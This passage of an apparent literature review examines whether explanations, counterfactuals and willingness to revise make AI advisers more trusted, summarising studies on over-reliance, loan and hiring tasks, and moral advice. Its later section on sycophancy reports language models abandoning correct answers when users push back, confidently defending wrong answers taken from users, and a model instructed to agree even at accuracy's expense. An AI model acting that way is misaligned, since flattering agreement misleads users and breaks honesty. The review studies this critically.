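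Everyone in the two individual experiments saw an argument, so those experiments can't show how many people would have switched after seeing an answer alone. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier made that comparison in large groups in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*. The right answer to a reasoning problem spread when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

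This is good evidence that reasons can improve appropriate reliance between people, at least on some problems. Trouche, Sander and Mercier deliberately chose problems where argument should matter most, and they cite earlier work in which confidence did better. In one study of pairs solving easy mathematical problems, the more confident partner was wrong in 12 cases, and the pair adopted the wrong answer in 7 of them.

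The puzzles also differ from the crossroads because an argument about Linda contains everything a reader needs to check it. The navigator, by contrast, gives the local a new fact, that a landslide has blocked the other path, which the local can't see from the crossroads. The local can judge whether a landslide is likely there and whether it would matter, but has to take the navigator's word that one happened. People need some trust in an adviser before reasons of this kind can have any effect, so the puzzle experiments are a poor guide to how such reasons affect trust.

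### Explanations and ratings of AI advisers

Most research on AI advisers has asked people how much they trust the system. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much its users trusted it. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main influence on it.

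Some individual studies find much larger effects. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants judged 15 loan applications with each AI system they used, then answered questions about how reliable, predictable and accurate it seemed. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic explanations, 3.87 with explanations that gave context, and 4.22 with interactive ones. The gap between the first and last is nearly two standard deviations. An effect that large from a preliminary study calls for caution, and the interactivity may have raised trust as much as the reasons did.

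The same study found that explanations raised novices' ratings most, while experts' trust was closer to what each system deserved. This is slightly uncomfortable for anyone who wants explanations to help people judge a system, because novices were the least able to tell whether an explanation was any good.

### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

The main result in Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, concerns reliance, although the title refers to trust. The researchers measured how often people's final decisions matched the AI's recommendation.

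In one experiment, 752 people played hiring managers. Each candidate had a score from 1 to 5 for education and another for experience. A formula determined who should be hired, and participants had to infer it from ten past decisions. For each candidate, they decided alone, saw a language model's recommendation, and then decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. Another also saw one line of reasoning that led to the recommendation, and a third group saw three. The researchers had prepared this text from the model's own reasoning. (Whether such text reflects how a model decides is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

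For the last 20 of the 40 candidates, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which counted for more in the formula than either of the other two scores. The researchers told them that the AI could not see this score.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, participant also knows personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
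| Gain in accuracy once participants know personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Seeing the AI's reasoning made people agree with it more often, and the effect was larger when they had good grounds to overrule it. In cases of real disagreement, the effect was probably larger than the measured increase of about 4 percentage points, because that figure also counts candidates on whom the participant and the AI agreed from the start.

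Chen, Gao and Liang argue that seeing the AI's reasoning led participants to use less of their own knowledge. The smaller gains in accuracy only partly support this. When people had the same information as the AI, seeing its reasoning made their decisions slightly more accurate, so the groups that saw reasoning started from a higher level and had less room to improve. Their smaller gains do not by themselves mean that they ended up making worse decisions.

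Even so, the result fits poorly with Dorsch and Moll's account. In their story, reasons allow the local to weigh the navigator's recommendation against years of experience. Here, people who saw reasons gave *less* weight to knowledge that only they had. Seeing three lines of reasoning rather than one also made no detectable difference. If people had been assessing the arguments, the extra reasoning would probably have had some effect, so its mere presence seems to have been persuasive.

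### More confident, but no more accurate

An experiment can separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the reasons for it by showing them one at a time. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where 27 people each solved up to 16 visual puzzles with a missing panel to work out. Participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a paragraph written by a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

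| | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but had little effect on their confidence in their own final answers. The explanation raised that confidence with little change in accuracy, though with only 27 people, the study may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. People's greater confidence in their own answers is also at best indirect evidence that they trusted the AI more.

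A follow-up with 100 people had similar results. Participants who worked alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles. Those who saw the AI's answer solved between 53.5% and 60.5%, and adding an explanation made no significant difference.

Cohen and colleagues then ran a third study, on logic questions from the American law school admission test, and got a very different result. They divided 80 people into four groups of 20 and arranged for the AI to be right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time. People who also saw an explanation written by a language model were right 72.5% of the time, more often than the AI.

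The improvement came from both sides. With an explanation, people chose the AI's answer on 89.2% of the questions it got right, and found the correct answer on 47.5% of those it got wrong. Without one, the figures were 62.5% and 27.5%. Overall accuracy is the average of the two figures, weighted by how often the AI was right:

- with an explanation: 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%
- without one: 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%

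This is the clearest case among these AI studies of reasons improving appropriate reliance, and it resembles the findings on human arguments. Someone who reads an argument about a logic question can check each step against the question on the screen, and a faulty step may point to the right answer. A paragraph about a pattern of shapes is harder to check. But the explanations of the logic questions may also have been better, since they came from ChatGPT-5, a newer model than the one that explained the visual puzzles. Even with these explanations, people missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

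### Does it matter whether the reasons are good?

If people trust an adviser because it reasons well, its advice should persuade them more when it gives good reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this with everyday moral dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic option).

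In the researchers' first study, 189 people read advice that a language model had written but that was attributed to either ChatGPT or a human with a doctorate in philosophy. People rated the philosopher as more reliable, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic. But the attribution made no significant difference to their answers.

In the second study, 490 people gave their own view of a dilemma and then tried a chatbot called AdviceAI. The researchers had instructed it to give some of them useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of a project, it suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this version's advice much lower (an average of −33 against 38, on a scale from −50 to 50).

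Everyone then received sensible advice on the dilemma, supposedly from the same chatbot. Some people were advised to be selfish and others to be altruistic. The two kinds of advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been useful earlier, and about 29 points apart when it had been useless. The difference between 24 and 29 points could easily be due to chance. People still rated the useless version as less trustworthy at the end, but its bad record had not made its advice less persuasive.

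The third study varied the reasons. All 663 participants used the good version of AdviceAI, which then recommended the selfish option in one of three ways:

- with good reasons, for instance that the extra $100 could pay for future upgrades or education
- with no reasons, followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma so that the advice was equally long
- with absurd reasons, for instance that laptops become sentient and might feel unappreciated at $200

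The recommendation alone moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Adding good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it.

People rated AdviceAI as most trustworthy when it gave good reasons, less trustworthy when it gave none, and least trustworthy when its reasons were absurd. People who read good reasons were also more likely than those who read none to report that the reasons had made them rethink their answer. Good reasons therefore made AdviceAI seem more trustworthy and people more likely to feel persuaded, but had no detectable effect on persuasion itself. Similarly, the ratings that Hase and Bansal's students gave an explanation did not predict whether it had helped them.

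### Deferring and evaluating

Landes and colleagues interpret their results by distinguishing between deferring to an adviser and evaluating the adviser's reasons. People who believe a physicist about an exotic state of matter are deferring, because they can't verify the claim and the physicist seems to know. If someone decides against an expensive mountain bike because a friend points out that the ride to work is flat and paved, they are evaluating a reason, which they can do even if the friend knows nothing about bikes.

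Neither removing the reasons nor a record of useless advice had a detectable effect on the advice's influence. Removing the reasons should have weakened it if participants were evaluating them, and the poor record should have weakened it if they were deferring to a source they respected. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to one piece of advice at a time. They glance at it and, if nothing looks badly wrong, move towards it because the AI recommended it. The researchers compare this to running AI-written code after checking only that it seems good enough to try.

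That reading fits the data, but it is tentative, partly because the study could easily have missed a real 3-point advantage for good reasons. The average shift across the groups given good reasons and no reasons was 8.4 points, which implies a shift of roughly 10 points for good reasons, compared with 7 for none. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation, or roughly 9 points.

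The other reason is that the good reasons were rather obvious. Most people can work out for themselves that an extra $100 is useful, and a bare recommendation to take the money may have been enough to remind them. Those people would have changed their view because of a reason they supplied themselves. In the Linda puzzle, by contrast, the argument contains a step that most people had missed. People may respond to reasons only when they hadn't already thought of them. A stronger model than the one in this study (GPT-4o, from 2024) might offer more reasons of that kind.

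### Advice about a runaway trolley

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found much the same with a harder dilemma. (A 2026 version is titled *Justification optional*.) Their 1,269 participants read advice for or against pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. The advice came with or without an argument, from either ChatGPT or an unnamed "moral advisor". The table gives the share who then thought that pushing the stranger was right.

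| Adviser and advice | With an argument | Without an argument |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in favour | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT, against | 27% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, in favour | 75% | 78% |
| Moral adviser, against | 18% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the researchers detected no effect from adding an argument. If anything, advice to push the stranger was slightly more effective without one. The same was true for both the moral adviser and ChatGPT, so the result isn't specific to how people treat machines. Krügel and colleagues suspect that the dilemma itself is responsible, since people facing an agonising choice may welcome any advice that settles it. If so, the result might not apply to a loan application or a fork in a path.

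Again, giving an argument changed people's ratings but not their judgements. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen an argument rated the advice's plausibility at 4.31 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.49 for those who hadn't. They also rated ChatGPT's moral authority a little higher (2.79 against 2.29).

These ratings may be weak evidence of why people followed the advice. People gave them after making their judgement, and those who had followed ChatGPT found the same advice more plausible than those who had followed the moral adviser did. Krügel and colleagues think people may have been rationalising a decision they had already made. If so, an argument might raise ratings by making a choice easier to defend afterwards, which would explain why it had no effect on the choice itself.

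### Which adviser would people ask?

Outside a laboratory, people often choose whom to ask for advice, and reasons might affect that choice more than what they do with the advice. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, had 121 people complete a questionnaire about their values and used the results to build three AI advisers for each person.

For example, someone who cares more about kindness than achievement might have to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. One adviser recommends the party because being there shows care for the friend, so both its decision and its reasons match the person's values. A second recommends the party because it would strengthen the person's reputation, so only its decision matches. A third recommends staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself,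 so only its reasons match.

Across eight dilemmas, people most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision (40%), followed by the one that shared both (31%) and the one that shared only their decision (29%). This seems to conflict with the other moral studies, because it suggests that people care a lot about why an adviser recommends something.

A closer comparison weakens that conclusion. If shared reasons attracted people, the adviser that matched them on both reasons and decision should have been clearly more popular than the one that matched only on the decision, but the gap was only 1.9 points (p=.54). Park and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted an alternative to their own view, argued from values they already held. But the recommendation may not always have been an alternative, because the researchers inferred each person's preferred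 decision from the questionnaire. Somebody who values kindness might still want to stay at home and work.

People no longer clearly favoured one adviser when they considered using the same three for new tasks, such as screening job applicants or replying to an apology. The share who refused all three was 12% for consulting an adviser, 27% for letting it draft a message that they could edit, and 38% for letting it act for them. The questions about consulting and acting covered the same six tasks, so the difference between 12% and 38% reflects how much control people would be giving up. People with stronger values were more likely to refuse to consult an adviser or let it draft a message.

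All three advisers gave reasons, so the study can't show whether people prefer an adviser that gives reasons to one that doesn't. It does suggest that giving reasons has a limited effect. After hearing each adviser explain itself eight times, people were mostly willing to consult at least one, but in more than a third of cases they would not let any of them act.

### Ratings, reliance and better decisions

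The evidence that reasons increase trust is strongest when trust is measured by ratings. People rated AI advisers higher when they gave reasons in the loan study and in both of the moral studies that compared reasons with none, and the correlation across 90 studies is in the same direction. The studies of human persuaders add little here because they measured whether people changed their minds, not what they thought of the persuader.

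Evidence that people rely more on an adviser when it gives reasons is mixed. Reasons made a large difference on logic questions, a small one in the hiring task, and no detectable difference in the moral dilemmas. One explanation is that reasons change what people do when they supply a missing step. That would also explain why people's ratings of an adviser don't always match how much they rely on it, since an obvious reason can make an adviser seem thoughtful without giving anyone a new reason to change their mind.

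Better decisions also seem to require that people can check the reasons against something they can see or work out. Readers of the logic questions had the whole problem in front of them, and they caught more of the AI's mistakes when it gave explanations. Participants in the hiring task could not find the problem by inspecting the AI's argument, because every statement in it could be true. The argument left out personality fit, and participants had to remember that this mattered and consider it themselves. The local at the crossroads faces the same difficulty. The navigator may give an excellent reason for taking the north path, and the local may then stop thinking about the river that floods it every spring.

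## Do people trust a partner more when it can say what would change its decision?

The local at the crossroads can bring the forgotten river back into the decision by asking, "What if the river is high?" Dorsch and Moll have this kind of exchange in mind when they recommend counterfactuals. Most experiments test a simpler version: the system prints one prepared what-if under its recommendation, and the conversation ends there.

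The hypothesis combines three things an adviser might do: state a counterfactual, answer "what if" questions, and revise its decision when someone raises a good objection. An adviser can do any one of these without the others. A leaflet can list counterfactuals but can't take questions. A program can answer every "what if" question and still print the same recommendation after its user has proved it wrong. A flatterer backs down at every objection, good or bad, so it can't say beforehand which facts would change the decision. An experiment on one of these behaviors therefore tells us little about the other two.

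### Finding the smallest change

A counterfactual explanation compares the real case with an imaginary one that resembles it but gets a different result. In the notation of *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the real case is x and its output is y, and the task is to find a similar case x′ whose output y′ differs from y. If f is the model and d measures the distance between two cases, a program searches for the x′ that makes

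d(x, x′) as small as possible, while f(x′) ≠ f(x).

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) describes finding a counterfactual as looking for a nearby point on the other side of the model's decision boundary. A model that predicts a number, such as a house price, has no such boundary, so the designer sets a threshold that the counterfactual's prediction must pass.

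Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 2 points for every $1,000 of income and 5 points for every year in their current job, and takes away 1 point for every $1,000 they want to borrow. It approves anyone with at least 100 points. Someone who earns $40,000, has held the same job for 6 years and asks for $20,000 scores 80 + 30 − 20 = 90, so the model refuses the loan. Any one of these changes would supply the missing 10 points:

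- an income of $45,000 instead of $40,000
- a loan of $10,000 instead of $20,000
- 8 years in the job instead of 6

Dollars and years can't be compared directly, so the program might divide each change by how much that fact typically varies between applicants. If the typical variation is $20,000 for income, $10,000 for the loan and 5 years for the job, the three distances are 0.25, 1 and 0.4. The income change is the smallest, so the program would report that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more.

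This may be the smallest change, but asking for a smaller loan would be more useful, because the applicant could do that this afternoon and may have no way to earn more. To give people something they can act on, a designer has to tell the program which facts they can change and how easily.

### Do people learn from the counterfactuals they like?

Researchers have developed many ways to generate counterfactuals but have rarely checked whether they help people. Röber and colleagues cite a review in which only 7% of the papers that proposed a method had tested it on users.

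Psychologists tested this with two invented apps, one that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving and one that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. In the first of four experiments, 177 people each saw 16 cases with the app's verdict and an explanation. Some read counterfactuals, for instance that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more. Others read much the same content as a reason, for instance that Zoe was under the limit because she drank little.

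People rated the counterfactuals as more helpful, and their ratings of trust and satisfaction showed broadly the same pattern. They then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases, and those who read counterfactuals did no better than those who read reasons (p=.71). Predictions were right 66% of the time for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Another 173 people had to imagine that the new cases were about themselves and decide whether they would drive or handle the chemical. This time, people who had read counterfactuals made slightly better decisions, but only when the app's verdict was "safe". When it was "unsafe", people did better with reasons. In both situations, the explanation that mentioned the dangerous outcome worked better, so the warning may have mattered more than whether the explanation was a counterfactual.

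In the last two experiments, all of the apps' answers and explanations were wrong. People no longer preferred counterfactuals. They also went along with the alcohol app less often than the chemical app, presumably because they knew enough about drinking to recognise its mistakes. This fits Dorsch and Moll's picture of the local, who can use prior knowledge to judge an explanation.

These experiments compared counterfactuals with reasons, so they can't show whether a counterfactual is better than no explanation. Röber and colleagues included a group with no explanation when they asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Other groups saw a feature chart, a single counterfactual, or a range of values that would have changed the AI's prediction. In the final round, people chose for each house whether to make the estimate themselves or leave it to the AI.

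People who had seen ranges chose the AI significantly more often than people who had seen no explanation, but people who had seen single counterfactuals did not. Ranges also improved people's own estimates, while the improvement from single counterfactuals could have been due to chance (p=.079). This seems to make sense, because a range covers more cases. If the navigator says, "I'd take the ridge if the river were 80 centimetres deep," the local still has to guess what the navigator would do at 60. If the navigator says, "I'd take the ridge at anything above 50," the local knows. Most counterfactuals are single ones, including those in Dorsch and Moll's template.

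But ranges did not help people predict the AI's answer for a new house. When the researchers hid three of the ten facts about a house, the difference between the groups disappeared because everyone relied heavily on the AI. People who know they are missing information may rely on an AI without needing an explanation.

Other results are also mixed. A review in *Features of Explainability* (2022) notes that people tend to rate counterfactual explanations well, but that these did not improve performance appreciably more than other kinds. In *ACTER* (2024), people saw explanations of car crashes involving an AI driver. They found counterfactuals more useful and more detailed than the alternative, but were no better with them at identifying and correcting the failure. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) reports a clearer benefit.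 People had to tell a flawed game-playing AI from a normal one, and succeeded far more often with counterfactuals generated by a program than with the nearest matches from recorded games. Some of the recorded matches were poor, and many people found them confusing.

A counterfactual can also be correct without answering the question people have. The app in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Driven Symptom Checker* (2022) suggested temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries at the side of the head, and explained that it would have suggested a migraine if the user's scalp and jaw had not hurt. The app chose that comparison, and the researchers suspect that people wanted to know why the symptoms couldn't mean something else, such as a stroke.

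### When counterfactuals make people doubt the machine

If counterfactuals prompt people to think harder about advice, they could lower trust in a bad adviser. Lee and Chew tested this with seven therapists and ten laypeople in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Participants watched videos of stroke patients lifting a hand to the mouth, as if drinking, and scored the quality of the movement. They then saw an AI's score and could change their own.

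Each participant used two versions of the system. One showed a chart of the three measurements that had influenced the AI most. The other added counterfactuals, such as how much smaller two of the joint angles would have to be for the AI to score the movement as limited. Lee and Chew deliberately chose cases that the AI often got wrong, so its advice was right in three of the eight cases in each version.

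Adding counterfactuals made people follow the AI less. Lee and Chew report the changes as shares of all cases, but splitting the cases by whether the AI was right or wrong is more informative.

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 11 fewer, of 35 cases | 28 fewer, of 50 cases |
| Followed right advice | 6 fewer, of 21 cases | 4 fewer, of 30 cases |
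| Right decisions overall | 5 more, of 56 cases | 24 more, of 80 cases |

The laypeople became more selective. They followed wrong advice much less often (by 56 percentage points) and right advice only a little less often (by 13 points). The therapists seem to have become more sceptical of all the advice, since they followed wrong advice 31 points less often and right advice 29 points less often. The therapists' decisions improved only because most of the advice was wrong. If the AI had been right in 80 cases out of 100 and people had reacted in the same way, the therapists would have avoided about 6 mistakes and made about 23 new ones. The laypeople would have avoided about as many mistakes as they made.

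Self-reported trust also fell, from 74 out of 100 with the chart alone to 45 with counterfactuals. This clearly counts against the hypothesis if it is about ratings or reliance, because counterfactuals lowered both. If the hypothesis is about appropriate reliance, the result modestly supports it, since 45 is closer than 74 to what a system with a success rate of 37.5% deserved. Dorsch and Moll could reply that they had accurate systems in mind, but then they should claim only that counterfactuals make *good* advisers seem trustworthy, which is narrower than their original premise.

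Irritation may also explain some of the lost trust. The counterfactuals were lines of text with variable names like "MaxShoulderAbduction", added to a chart that people could read at a glance. With the counterfactuals, people took 18 seconds longer over each decision and found the system more frustrating. The study had 17 participants, so it is hard to say how much irritation contributed.

### Asking the machine "what if?"

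In 2020, the Swedish public employment service introduced an AI tool to help decide what support jobseekers should get. *What do you base that conclusion on?* (Berman, 2026) reports that the tool listed ten factors behind each recommendation, such as how long the person had been out of work, but did not explain what each had contributed. One caseworker complained that they could not understand what had decided the outcome when the answer was no. A single prepared counterfactual might have helped, but being able to ask about any of the ten factors seems better.

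In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 participants judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice, while the other groups could also explore explanations of it. They could change any fact about the applicant and see the new prediction, or ask for the smallest change that would reverse the current one. They could also ask which facts mattered most, how one fact affected predictions in general, and what steps had led to the decision.

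One group had these tools on a dashboard, and a second used them through a chat with fixed options. A third used a version of that chat that also prompted them to check the facts they had based their own decision on. The last group typed questions in their own words to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer when they disagreed with it, both overall and by who was right.

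| | Switched to the AI's answer | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 31% | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 57% | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Chat with fixed options | 58% | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| The same chat, with prompts | 57% | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Language-model chat | 57% | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people switch to the AI's answer far more often, as the hypothesis predicts if it is about reliance. But they followed bad advice more often as well as good. When people were right and the AI was wrong, those who saw only its advice kept their answer more than half the time, while those who could question the chatbot kept theirs about one time in nine. The differences in final accuracy were not significant.

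The chatbot most resembled the conversation at the crossroads, and its users were the most prone to over-reliance. They were also the worst at identifying which facts had most influenced the model's decisions, after conversations that took up much of an hour-long session. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do. Fluent answers to one's own questions could easily produce this illusion. *Show Me How* (2025), which also had a chatbot explain counterfactuals, reports signs of the same problem among novices but not among better-informed users, although it did not measure over-reliance directly.

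The effect on ratings was weaker than the effect on behaviour. People who used the dashboard or either of the fixed-option chats rated the AI as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only its advice did. They did not rate it as significantly more reliable or report significantly more trust in it.

What-if questions were only part of the package, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed. The participants and the AI also worked from the same eleven facts about each applicant, which left little room for questions like the local's about the river, which can bring in something the navigator has missed.

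### When the machine asks the questions

In *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, Tian, Amin and Yin (2026) studied the reverse arrangement, in which the AI questions the person's reasoning. Participants predicted whether a house had sold for a low, medium or high price, picked the facts that supported their prediction, and stated their confidence. The AI then asked, for example, how their confidence would change if they also considered the quality of the kitchen. After they answered, it showed how its own confidence in their prediction would change, and what past sales indicated. It never revealed its own prediction.

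Tian and colleagues compared this question-asking AI with an ordinary system that displayed a prediction, a confidence score and a feature explanation. People who answered the AI's questions matched its wrong predictions less often (54% against 67%), but they also missed more of its right ones (28% against 20%). The AI was right about eight of the ten houses, so the second difference affected more decisions. On average, each person matched about 0.25 fewer wrong predictions and about 0.6 fewer right ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

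The comparison is a little unfair, because people in the questioning group never saw the predictions they were supposedly following or rejecting. Hiding advice reduces reliance on it, whatever questions come with it. Still, over-reliance fell only among people who knew something about the property market, which suggests that the questions contributed to the drop in that group.

People rated this AI as no more trustworthy than the ordinary system, and 75 of the 102 who gave a usable answer would have preferred a direct recommendation. Some found the questions confusing. The system was more or less meant to make people doubt their answers, and one person complained that it "made me doubt my answers more".

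In 2025, Ma and colleagues published a method called Human-AI Deliberation. As Tian and colleagues describe it, the person and the AI each give a decision with reasons, then discuss where they differ. Ma and colleagues reported that people relied on the AI more appropriately, and did better at the task, than with a conventional explainable system. This result is encouraging for Dorsch and Moll, who also want a dialogue in which each side can correct the other. But the method changes many things at once, so the benefit may not come from the counterfactuals. Tian and colleagues object that the method leaves people to work out for themselves what a disagreement implies about their own reasoning.

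### Changing a decision or giving in?

So far, the adviser has only had to say what would change its decision. Counterfactual responsiveness also requires it to change the decision when it should. Suppose the navigator recommends the north path. If the local says the footbridge washed out last week, the navigator should reconsider. If the local says only, "I don't think that's right," the navigator has reason to check the map again, but not yet to change paths.

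*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) builds this distinction into test questions for language models. Some questions include only the user's belief that a certain answer is correct. Others report that two independent experts agree on the answer. In a third version, the model answers first, and the user then asks, "Are you sure?" and endorses a wrong answer. A model that treats a user's hunch the same as an expert consensus is not responsive in Dorsch and Moll's sense. This fault is usually called sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

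Language models have often failed such tests. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews experiments in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and become less accurate, and in which ChatGPT often could not defend a correct answer against invalid arguments. Its own experiment separated the effect of the user's disagreement ("I think you are wrong") from that of the alternative answer the user proposed. For short factual answers, almost all the effect came from the proposed answer. Models that seem to defer to an unhappy user may therefore sometimes just be repeating an answer that has appeared in the conversation.

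It can be hard to tell from a model's reply whether it has given in or been convinced. *SWAY* (2026) cites research in which objections with citations were the most effective at triggering sycophancy, but good objections often come with citations too. The model's tone may not help either. *PARROT* (2025) found that GPT-4, a model from 2023, often defended with high certainty the wrong answers it had adopted from users. Someone who sees an AI say, "You're right, the correct answer is B," learns that it can change its answer, but not whether it would have said the same to an equally confident user who was wrong.

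### Do people prefer an AI that agrees with them?

Recent experiments suggest that an AI earns more trust by always agreeing than by backing down only for good reasons, so people may not trust advisers for reasoning well. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who talked to a sycophantic model trusted it more than people who talked to a less agreeable one did. They had more confidence in its competence and thought it had more integrity.

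Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, come closer to testing responsiveness itself. They gave one language model four different sets of instructions:

- The *objective* version was to judge claims on their merits, and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason.
- The *softly sycophantic* version was to be supportive and raise disagreements very gently.
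- The *strongly sycophantic* version was to agree with the user, even at the expense of accuracy.
- The *default* version had no special instructions.

Naveed and Fain first had each version answer factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer. The objective version was right 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the strongly sycophantic version 9%.

Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the versions. Another 198 people used one for feedback on their emails. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and as less trustworthy than the default. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default on any of these ratings, perhaps because the default was already rather agreeable. On one test, it endorsed the user's stated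 view 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one.

This result is some evidence against the hypothesis. The version told to hold its position until someone offered a good reason to change it lost trust, even though that is close to a definition of sound epistemic practice. But it was also told to point out flaws in people's reasoning, and people may have disliked the criticism more than the firmness. They also couldn't see that it was more accurate, because the question of a four-day week has no answer key and they didn't watch the other versions abandon correct answers under pressure. The experiment shows what people think of a firm adviser when they can't check whether its firmness is justified, which is common but not always the case.

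People changed their opinions about equally often whichever version they talked to, despite rating the versions differently. But those who talked to the objective version were more likely than those who talked to the default one to become less confident in their opinions.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how agreement could mislead even someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence. Suppose a person is trying to find the rule behind some number sequences. An unbiased source picks examples according to the true rule, so each example d appears with probability p(d | true process). A sycophantic source picks examples that fit the person's guess, h*, so each appears with probability p(d | h*).

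If the true rule is "any increasing numbers" and the person's guess is "increasing even numbers", a sycophantic source offers 2, 4, 6 and then 10, 12, 14. Both examples follow the true rule, so the source has said nothing false. But a person who takes them for a fair sample becomes more and more certain of the wrong guess, and never sees a counterexample such as 3, 8, 11. To them, this feels like talking to a well-informed partner, which may be one reason people trust sycophantic systems. The source does the reverse of what Dorsch and Moll recommend, since it supplies examples that fit the guess and withholds the counterexamples.

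### People who change their minds

The premise of the hypothesis also applies to human partners, for whom the findings are mixed. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2022) found that people put more trust in those who stick with a failing plan after investing in it than in those who cut their losses, although textbooks treat sticking with such a plan as a mistake. The people who stuck to their plans also behaved in a more trustworthy way, so the trust was justified.

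In *The Self-Presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence*, John and colleagues (2019) found that entrepreneurs in a pitch competition tended to hold their ground when faced with contrary evidence, but those who backed down impressed investors more. In experiments, observers thought that people who refused to back down were confident but not very intelligent. Koetke and colleagues (2024) found that people trusted a scientist more, and believed the scientist's research more, when the scientist was described as intellectually humble, which roughly means aware that one's beliefs might be wrong.

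These findings may not conflict, because they seem to concern different kinds of trust. People who stick to a decision look loyal and dependable, which matters to anyone about to hand over money, while people who change their minds in response to evidence look intelligent, which matters to anyone who wants to know what is true. The hypothesis is about epistemic trust, so the studies by John and colleagues and by Koetke and colleagues are more relevant, and both support it. Their support is indirect, though, because reading that someone is humble is different from watching them admit a mistake, and a navigator who keeps changing paths may seem lost rather than humble.

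### The price of having been wrong

Every justified revision shows that the earlier decision was mistaken, or at least poorly supported. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much trust can be lost this way. In the study, 157 participants played students choosing courses with a human adviser. For some, the advising went smoothly. For others, the adviser initially missed that a course was invalid. The adviser then caught the problem by checking a rule book, or asked an AI to check the schedule, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged the error automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

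Participants rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, from 1 to 7.

| How the error came to light | No error | Error, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser checked the rule book | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Adviser asked the AI to check | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI flagged it automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

People trusted the adviser less after a corrected error, and rated them as less expert, less honest and less benevolent. The top row is the most interesting for the hypothesis because the rating fell by two points even though the adviser acted responsibly by looking up the rules, finding a mistake and correcting it. The drop was smaller when an AI was involved, but that difference could be due to chance.

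Kim and colleagues compared advisers who made and corrected an error with advisers who made none, so their results don't show that correcting oneself is a bad policy. The study did not include an adviser who made the same error and defended it, or one who changed a sound recommendation because the student complained. Those comparisons would show whether people value revision in itself, and the experiments with language models didn't include them either.

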